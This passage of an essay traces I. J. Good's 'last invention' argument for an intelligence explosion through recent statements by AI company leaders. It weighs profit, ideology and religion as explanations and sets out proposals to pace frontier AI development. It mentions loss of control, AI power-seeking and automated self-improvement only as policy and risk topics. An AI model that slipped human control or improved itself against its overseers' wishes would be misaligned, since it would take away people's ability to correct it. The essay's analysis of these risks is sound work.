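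Of the four men, Amodei comes closest to the last-invention thesis. He thinks that if the present trend holds, AI will be better than people at "essentially everything" within a few years. He still expects people to build "awe-inspiring and beautiful things". This is consistent with Good's claim, which was only that people would not need to invent.

Amodei also keeps a version of the docility condition, but he relies on outside testers instead of the machine's advice. He wants a law that would have them check powerful models for four dangers, including loss of control and automated AI research, and let the government block any model that fails.

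Amodei does not think that AI will inevitably seek power. He writes that people who believe this have mistaken "a vague conceptual argument" for "definitive proof", and that those who don't build AI systems underestimate how often neat stories turn out wrong. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is also a neat conceptual story, so by Amodei's standard Good was not justified in writing "unquestionably". Amodei bases his own forecast on trends he has measured, and says they might not continue.

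| | Machines improve machines | People need no longer invent | The machine must stay under control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Yes | Yes | Yes; the machine tells people how |
| Altman, 2025 | Yes, in "larval" form | No; good ideas become scarce | Yes; people solve alignment first |
| Zuckerberg, 2025 | Yes, in "glimpses" | No | Only a brief mention of risks |
| Zuckerberg, 2026 | Yes, and companies must compete at it | No; people direct the inventing | Replaced by a balance of power |
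| Musk, 2026 | Not clearly | Not stated; promises abundance | Not in these statements |
| Amodei, 2026 | Yes, already started | Nearly; AI better at almost everything | Yes; outside tests backed by law |

### What the idea is worth to a company

The last invention would be worth more than all other products, because every later product would come from it. If a company's managers value such a machine at $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output, spending $140 billion on it breaks even if the chance of success is about one in 700. Good did the same kind of calculation with a higher value and a lower cost, and got a break-even chance of one in a billion.

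The idea also makes speed valuable. If a month's delay lowers the company's chance of being first by one percentage point, the expected loss is $1 trillion, about seven times the original $140 billion. Almost any expense that saves time looks reasonable on these figures.

Good doubted that anyone would provide more than about $280 million, which is very roughly $3 billion in today's money. Meta alone expected to spend between $130 billion and $145 billion on capital investments in 2026, according to PPC Land, or about $3 billion every eight days. Much of that equipment also runs Meta's existing services, and advertising pays for it. Good's $100 billion estimate for simulating a whole brain would be about $1 trillion now, or seven to eight years of Meta's spending at that rate.

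Zuckerberg's August essay clearly shows a company using the argument in its own words. He reasons that a laboratory that holds back from self-improvement falls behind, so Meta and others "must collectively build out" enough computing power to compete and still serve the public. He opposes delays for a similar reason, writing that slowing American releases by even a month could let foreign models race ahead.

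Anthropic gave investors an earlier version of the idea in a 2023 fundraising document. According to TechCrunch, the company predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards. This could still come true, since it concerns later years. But Zuckerberg now writes that competitors copy innovations within months and that a lead of even two months is very valuable, which does not sound like an industry where one company is too far ahead to catch.

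The argument has also justified secrecy. In January 2016, a month after OpenAI was founded, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, emailed Musk and others about what would happen if AI improved very suddenly. He reasoned that if a safe AI were harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous build the unsafe one. OpenAI should therefore become less open as it got closer to building AI, he wrote, and it was fine not to share the science. He added that openness was useful for the time being because it helped with recruitment, so he was considering the company's interests as well as safety. OpenAI published the email in 2024 during its dispute with Musk.

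By 2026 some start-ups had made self-improving AI their business plan. Axios reported that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving with several colleagues to found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research in machine learning and science. The company plans to use its system first to improve its own AI. Its backing includes money and computing power from Google and funding led by two venture capital firms. Richard Socher's Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars for self-improving AI.

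The machine could be valuable without its investors getting their money back. Good estimated its value to humanity, and a company can keep only part of that, perhaps not much if competitors catch up quickly. Altman predicts that the cost of intelligence will eventually fall close to the cost of electricity. Customers would benefit greatly, but a company selling intelligence at that price would be unlikely to earn $100 trillion.

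A company also has less reason than the public to care about Good's remark that the machine's value could be positive or negative. If the machine is disastrous, shareholders can lose no more than they invested and everyone else bears the rest of the damage, so a company can find the bet attractive even when it is bad for the world.

### The explanation from profit

Some critics suspect that company leaders repeat the idea because it helps them raise money. Electrek points out that Musk made new claims about Tesla and AGI in March 2026, while the company's sales were declining for a second year, and sees them as an attempt to attach Tesla to the excitement about AI. Daly, a software consultant, calls Zuckerberg's essay "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy" in the blog post *The Future is for Everyone Meta*. Quartz wrote that Amodei's warnings in January also read as "a positioning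 statement".

This evidence is mostly about timing and motive. It is a good reason to check what the leaders say, especially when, like Zuckerberg in 2025, they give no figures. But people can believe something that also benefits them, and several founders held their views before they had much to sell. Shane Legg had concluded by about 2001 that AGI was coming, and Altman called superhuman machine intelligence a grave threat ten months before he helped launch OpenAI.

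Profit may instead have influenced who came to lead the largest AI companies. Many people have had ambitious ideas about AI, and investors gave the most money to those who promised the most. If so, these leaders would tend to believe sincerely in an intelligence explosion whether or not one is likely, and their agreement would be weak evidence for it.

The journalist Karen Hao gives a more elaborate version of this explanation in *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI based on hundreds of interviews. She compares AI companies to colonial empires, which took land and labour and justified this with a civilising mission. Her evidence includes low-paid workers in Kenya who labelled disturbing text for an OpenAI contractor, and communities in South America that opposed data centres because of the water they would use. She argues that the promise of AGI serves as the mission, and that OpenAI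 can reinterpret it as its needs change because AGI has no agreed definition. In her account, the promise first justified OpenAI's non-profit status and later justified raising billions and publishing less.

Sutskever's email supports her point about secrecy. Her evidence about workers would be serious even if an intelligence explosion were certain, but it has no bearing on whether one is, because an empire can misuse a true belief as easily as a false one.

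People sometimes answer the profit explanation by noting that Good wrote before there was an AI industry to fund. Good had no company that stood to gain from the last-invention claim, but he did use it in 1965 as part of his case for the expense of the machine. In 1962 he had already written of his cost estimate that the machine "would be cheap at the price".

### The explanation from ideology

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the race to build AGI comes from a group of related movements whose initials spell TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace these movements to early twentieth-century eugenics, whose supporters wanted to improve the human race by controlling who had children. The link is transhumanism, the belief that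 people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised that word in 1957, was president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

Gebru and Torres also offer evidence that the movements share members, money and ways of thinking, and they quote discriminatory remarks by some prominent people in them. DeepMind's history fits the claim about shared members and money. Its founders met Thiel through Yudkowsky, who had belonged to the Extropians' email list.

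Good wrote too early to belong to most of these movements, but one of his remarks from 1962 fits the theory surprisingly well. He said that if machine intelligence has a ceiling, his main hope was "specially bred men and women". He took the idea seriously enough to recommend an article by R. A. McConnell on how to breed people of greater genius than the world had ever known, and said McConnell should have submitted it to Good's own volume. Good treated breeding and engineering as two routes to the same result, much as Gebru and Torres would expect.

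He also thought breeding geniuses would probably be unnecessary, and he did not propose to stop anyone from having children. More importantly, no step of the 1965 argument depends on breeding, so a reader who finds the idea repellent can still accept that a machine might design a better machine.

The eugenic background is more relevant to how Good thought about intelligence. Eugenicists ranked people on a single scale of mental worth, and Good's 1962 plan uses a similar scale, rising from a lizard to a baby to Newton. If Marcus is right that intelligence has many dimensions, a single scale is misleading. That weakens the claim that one machine would soon surpass everyone at everything, but it does not rule out a loop in which AI systems get better at designing AI systems.

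Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on history. Engineers normally specify what a product is for and then test whether it does that safely. Nobody can write such a specification for a machine meant to do everything, so Gebru and Torres think developers should build systems with limited, well-defined purposes. AlphaFold is a good example because it has one purpose and researchers can check its predictions against experiments.

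In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, describes a similar set of beliefs as a faith in salvation by technology. He thinks it attracts wealthy technologists because it turns every problem into a technical one, promises endless growth and offers an escape from all limits, even death. He also argues against the beliefs. Exponential trends in nature end when something runs out, and he thinks Kurzweil and others have no good reason to exempt computing.

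Becker's point about limits is relevant to Altman's smooth curve and Amodei's exponential because both assume that a trend will continue. But we can know that a trend must end without knowing when. An intelligence explosion could stop far short of any physical limit and still produce machines much more capable than people.

### The explanation from religion

Scholars of religion have noticed that some writing about the singularity closely resembles older religious hopes. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci compared popular books by Moravec, Kurzweil and others with Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts. He found that both describe a flawed present, a transformed world to come, and people who receive new and better bodies to live in it. The comparison fits Kurzweil, who expects people and computers to merge by about 2045.

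The religious reading suits Good less well. He hoped that the machine would help the human race to survive, but he did not offer individuals eternal life or a new body. The best evidence for the reading is his 1962 statement that people would "at last have an effective *deus ex machina*". The Latin phrase means "god from the machine" and refers to the crane that lowered an actor playing a god onto the stage in ancient plays to resolve the plot. Good had also called his machine an oracle.

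The rest of the sentence sounds much less devout. Good was writing about machines that give political and economic advice, and his two conditions were that the advice be sensible and that the machines come in "impressive status-acquiring boxes". He was joking that politicians would listen to a machine if it looked important enough. He also allows for more doubt than believers usually do about their god. In the same essay he guesses the machine's price and date, admits that his expectations may be wrong, and considers what people will do if machines never become very intelligent.

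There is better evidence about the companies. In a 2013 blog post, Altman repeated a saying that the most successful people create religions. He added that the best founders are on a mission resembling a religion and start a company because that is the easiest way to pursue it. Hao has described a staff retreat where Sutskever burned a wooden effigy representing an AI with bad aims. These examples suggest that a sense of mission helps hold a company together, but they do not show that the mission is impossible.

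The religious label can also be a way to dismiss people. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warned against thinking about AI's risks "in a quasi-religious way", a criticism of people more alarmed than he was. The blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objected that this was an ad hominem attack meant to lower their status. Zvi has a point, since Amodei himself calls the arrival of powerful AI "a rite of passage". Sounding religious doesn't make a forecast right or wrong, so it has to be judged by the reasons for it.

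### Believers who want to slow down

Many people who believe in an intelligence explosion want AI development to slow down, which would be surprising if the belief were only a way to raise money. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that "We must slow the pace" at which companies improve AI, partly because AI had begun helping to build its successors. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Altman agreed that companies should pace themselves, and Musk replied, "Dario is right."

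One critic, the blogger Manton (2026), observed in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* that a successful company might benefit from a slowdown because its income would continue while its competitors stood still. Outlook India notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made his appeal.

One way to judge the appeal is by how much it would hurt Anthropic. Amodei (2026) followed it in November with more definite proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic will not use a model that advances the frontier for research on improving later models until 14 days after training it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is also delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, so investors evidently did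 not expect the measures to hurt the company much.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the voluntary 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and wants companies to stop. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models would reach a dangerous level. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes for the law, would total between one year and a year and a half. The longer total is close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei believes could greatly reduce the risk, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. By this rough calculation, his legal proposal could achieve what he says is needed, but the voluntary measure falls far short. The real delay would be shorter in both cases because people would continue their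 own research during the waits.

The profit explanation fits Häggström less well than it fits Amodei. Häggström takes the danger of recursive self-improvement at least as seriously as Amodei does, but he has no AI company, and if governments followed his advice, nobody could make money from building the machine.
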